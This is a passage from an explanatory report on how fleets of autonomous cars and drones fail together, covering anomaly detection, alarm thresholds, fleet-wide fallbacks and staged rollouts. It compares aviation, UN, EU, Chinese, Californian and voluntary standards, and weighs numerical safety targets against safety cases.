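Here x is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the scene internally, μ is the average of such lists in training, and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together. A large D means the scene is unusual. Other methods train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

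In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested such detectors for anomalies on 100 photographs containing things that the networks had not learned to recognise, such as animals and odd vehicles. When a detector based on the network's confidence was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, it also flagged 72% of the ordinary ones. Nayal and colleagues (2023) reduced that 72% to under 5% in *RbA*, partly by training with strange objects pasted into street scenes.

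This is a large improvement, but 5% of a two-megapixel image is still 100,000 pixels. Software would have to filter out small or brief patches before such a detector could be used to stop a car. The test also doesn't measure how often a car would stop needlessly in a day of ordinary driving, which is what an operator would most want to know.

An unfamiliarity detector would probably not have prevented Waymo's school-bus failures. School buses are common in American training data, and in the first failure the car made the wrong decision after it had stopped for the bus.

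### Missed faults and needless stops

Every detector needs a threshold. Suppose a car compares two speed measurements ten times a second. The differences are independent and normally distributed, and a fault shifts their average by four standard deviations.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per car | Faults caught within a second |
|---|---|---|
| One difference above 3σ | 97 an hour | Practically all |
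| One difference above 4σ | 2 an hour | 99.9% |
| One difference above 5σ | 1 in two days of driving | 82% |
| Three in a row above 3σ | 1 in 1,400 hours | 98% |

Waiting for three differences in a row works much better than raising the threshold, but it adds a short delay and would miss isolated spikes such as those that disrupted Qantas flight 72. In practice, errors also tend to persist, so false alarms are more common than the table suggests.

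If 3,000 cars each drive 15 hours a day, one false alarm per 1,400 hours means about 32 a day across the fleet from this check alone, and a car may run hundreds of checks. An operator can't let every false alarm stop a car in traffic.

The response should therefore depend on how likely the fault is to be real and on where the car is. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine. Stopping is the safer choice when

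p × (crash risk of carrying on with the fault) > crash risk of stopping.

If a real fault would make the car 2,000 times as dangerous as usual, driving two more miles with it carries a 1.6% risk of a crash. With the earlier figures, the car should stop on the city street if p is above about 1%, but on the motorway only if p is above about 38%. If p is between those values on the motorway, the car should slow down, gather more evidence and head for the exit. A single threshold for all roads would either leave too many faulty cars driving in the city or stop too many working ones on the motorway.

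### Measures for a whole fleet

A fallback that is safe for one car may be unsafe when hundreds of cars use it at once. Companies could keep more remote assistants on duty than an ordinary day requires, but few would pay for several times the usual staff in case of a blackout. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity, according to SFCTA.

Sharing answers between cars would reduce the assistants' work. If 20 cars are waiting at the same dark junction, one assistant could confirm for all of them that drivers are taking turns. But a wrong answer would mislead all 20 cars, so sharing suits simple questions that the cars can partly check for themselves.

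Operators also need a way to shut down in stages, starting before the streets fill up. Ordering 800 cars to stop immediately would repeat what happened in Wuhan. If the company instead stops taking bookings and lets each car finish its trip and park, the number still driving falls steadily. With an average of ten minutes left per trip and the usual spread of trip lengths, about 40 of the 800 would still be driving after half an hour.

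New software can also go out in stages, so that a fault doesn't reach every car on the same day. Suppose an update causes a serious mistake once per 100,000 miles on average. If 1% of a fleet like Waymo's receives it first, those cars drive about 40,000 miles a week and have a 95% chance of encountering the mistake within seven or eight weeks. With 10% of the fleet, reaching that chance takes five or six days, but ten times as many cars are exposed.

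Geographic limits keep cars away from floods, fires and crowds. They depend on a timely warning and a working connection to the cars, so a car that has already lost its connection won't receive an instruction to leave.

This is why every car should be able to reach a safe place without a network. Before entering a tunnel or an elevated expressway, a car could check that it can reach the other end without help. Operators could rehearse the failure by disconnecting one car at a time on different roads and recording where it stops. By the 3/N rule, 300 drills without a bad stop would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of such disconnections end in one. These drills would have been a good test of Baidu's cars, although they wouldn't show what happens when many cars look for parking spaces at once.

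### What the rules cover

Few of the main rules and standards deal directly with many vehicles failing together.

| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Rare failures it addresses | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft system-safety rule | In force | Equipment failures in one aircraft, including common causes | Analysis, with ground, flight or simulator tests where needed |
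| European work on machine learning in aviation | Guidance and proposals | Inputs outside the conditions a network was trained for | Checks on data, training and performance, including tests in simulation |
| US Part 108 for drones | Proposed | Lost links, failed data services, conflicts with other aircraft | Tests against industry standards that the FAA accepts |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Failures and critical traffic situations | Safety case, audits, and simulation, track and road tests |
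| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Failed components, lost connectivity | Documents, track and road tests, and simulation that the maker has shown to be credible |
| China after Wuhan | Local inspections; national rule in preparation | Driving without remote help, in a draft standard | Detailed national provisions still to come |
| California's rules | In force | Lost links, stranded cars, emergency zones | Description of a safety case, test miles, some simulation |
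| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Sensor limits and unforeseen situations without a fault | Analysis, simulation, track and road tests |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A broad list of hazards, including sensors and communications | Safety case with independent assessment |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that a car can always reach a safe stop without its communication link. The evidence could be a description of the backup computer, simulations of lost connections and results from road driving.

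### Aircraft and machine learning

The one-in-a-billion target comes from the aircraft rule. A 2024 revision added limits on hidden faults for cases where two failures would together cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that the probability of the hidden fault is no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup sensor that fails once in 10,000 hours would need a test about every ten hours to meet this limit. If it were tested every 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, the probability of a hidden fault would be far above the limit.

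Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. This takes the place of a failure probability, which regulators don't assign to such software. Tracing is difficult with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from a huge number of learned values that don't correspond to separate requirements.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, therefore proposes what it calls learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper, a developer defines the conditions in which a network will work, shows that the training data cover them, and estimates how well the network performs on new data. The aircraft should also monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA plans to address more independent automation later. In November 2025 EASA followed the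 paper with a first proposal for detailed specifications.

### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Most commercial drones in the United States still need an individual waiver to fly beyond their operator's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Part 108 would replace these waivers with general rules. The final version was due by 7 December 2026 and had been under White House review since July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

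The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises the proposal, under which operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage, have procedures for a lost link, and report each loss of communication or failure of a data service. Approved data services could help keep drones apart, and the FAA would consider flights of several drones under one operator case by case. Manufacturers would have to protect drones against deliberate electronic interference.

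The proposal doesn't define "adequate" coverage in numbers. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* recommends a link that works more than 99% of the time. That would be easier to enforce, but it would allow the link to fail for up to 36 seconds an hour. Most drones could safely lose the link for one second at a time, but if all 36 seconds came at once, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 720 metres without supervision. A useful rule would also limit how long any single gap can last.

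The proposed right-of-way rule has been more contentious. Drones would give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. A crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would sometimes have to give way to the drone, although Ryan lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January.

The rule makes sense for drones that can detect only aircraft that broadcast. But it requires a pilot to spot and avoid a small drone, and the Potomac collision showed how unreliable eyesight is even for spotting an airliner. Satellite jamming may also stop an aircraft with working equipment from broadcasting a usable position.

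### The UN regulation and China

UN Regulation No. 185 lets a manufacturer obtain approval in one participating country and have others recognise it. Countries have six months from the notice of 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

UN regulation of automated driving systems relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, and on monitoring cars in service, than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Simulation counts as evidence, and the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes a framework for judging a simulation's credibility. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a security company, reports that the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody takes over when asked. That term is better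 than "minimal risk condition" because a stop may reduce the risk without coming close to minimising it.

The draft reporting rules may not cover this problem. In April 2026, SAE International, an engineering association, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach its fallback state, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On that reading, they would not have to report a robotaxi that stopped as designed in the fast lane of an expressway. This is a serious omission, because such stops are common enough to reveal a weakness before anyone dies.

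China has so far responded to the Wuhan failure mainly through permits and inspections. The Star reports that the pause in new permits was at least the second connected with Baidu, after one in late 2024 that followed protests about taxi drivers' jobs. A pause limits how many cars can fail together, but it doesn't change what they do when they fail. The planned national rule may do more. China's representative told the UN working group in January that the rule would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

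### California's rules

California has the most specific requirements for the failures that blocked San Francisco's streets. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to continuously monitor each driverless car and its communication link, using a redundant communications network. The company must also describe what the car does if the link weakens or fails, and explain how a failing car can come to a controlled stop, away from moving traffic where practicable.

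Since 1 July 2026, staff who know the car's situation have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Some dispatchers waited far longer during the blackout. When officials send an emergency message about an area, the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid that area. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so some cars could still drive into a new emergency zone before the order reaches them.

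People who drive a car remotely need a special permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The deployment rules limit how long an ambulance crew can be kept waiting for an answer. They set no such limit for a car waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out, although long waits of that kind clogged the streets.

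A company also has to submit a description of its safety case. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so companies must state which standards and methods they used. They describe how the evidence supports the case but don't have to submit all of it. The department can consult outside experts and ask for more evidence.

Most applicants must first complete 50,000 test miles. Completing them without a failure could show only that failures happen less often than about once in 17,000 miles, while human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles. The test miles are a useful check that a system basically works, but nearly all the evidence about rare events has to come from the safety case.

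Companies need new approval to add a road type, enlarge their operating area or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. The requirement doesn't list new software or a larger fleet, though both can create new dangers, as Waymo's school-bus failures and the blackout showed.

After problems appear, the department can reduce a fleet's size, hours or area without suspending the whole permit. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. Companies must also file quarterly reports on stranded cars. These should be more informative than the old reports on every switch out of automated mode, which the department dropped because many of the switches were routine or precautionary.

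### Two voluntary standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, while a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken components. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazards safe and to find unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Under the standard, they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

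UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Koopman was its main technical author. It contains long lists of things that developers might otherwise forget and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Under the standard, companies should also keep measuring whether the assumptions in their safety case hold on the road. For example, if a case assumes that remote assistants reply within a minute, the company should track reply times and revise the case when replies take longer.

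Neither standard is binding by itself, but regulators can give them some force. California, for example, requires safety cases to follow relevant standards and best practices.

### Numerical targets or safety arguments?

Aviation's record supports the case for strict numerical targets. A limit on failures per hour applies to every manufacturer, lets engineers compare designs, and gives a regulator clear grounds to reject a design. California instead requires that a vehicle not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined, as Inside Global Tech points out, so a company and a regulator could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

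A note to the requirements in the European Union's 2022 regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. To demonstrate this on the road with 95% confidence, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 15 hours a day would take almost two years to reach that total, and its software would change many times during that period.

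A company could calculate the figure instead, but the result would depend heavily on its assumptions, especially about how often failures share a cause. A precise target can encourage engineers to defend the assumptions that let them meet it. A target per hour or per mile also doesn't distinguish between cars stopping separately and all stopping at once.

A safety argument can directly address what all the cars share, what happens if that fails, and the reasons to believe that account. It can also include causes that nobody can assign a probability to, such as a faulty software update. This makes it the better tool for interaction and communication failures.

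The weakness of a safety case is that people can write a persuasive argument for a conclusion they have already accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In an official review published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the work on the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left 40% of the hazards open. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who can see the evidence itself and is free to reject the case.

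The two approaches work best together if the numerical limits apply to events that are common enough to count. Suppose a regulator allowed one stop in a live motorway lane per million motorway miles. A large fleet could demonstrate compliance within weeks or months by driving three million motorway miles without such a stop. Regulators could set similar limits on how long a stopped car waits for help, how long it blocks the road, and how many cars depend on one server. The safety case would then need to include an argument that meeting these limits also keeps rarer disasters unlikely.
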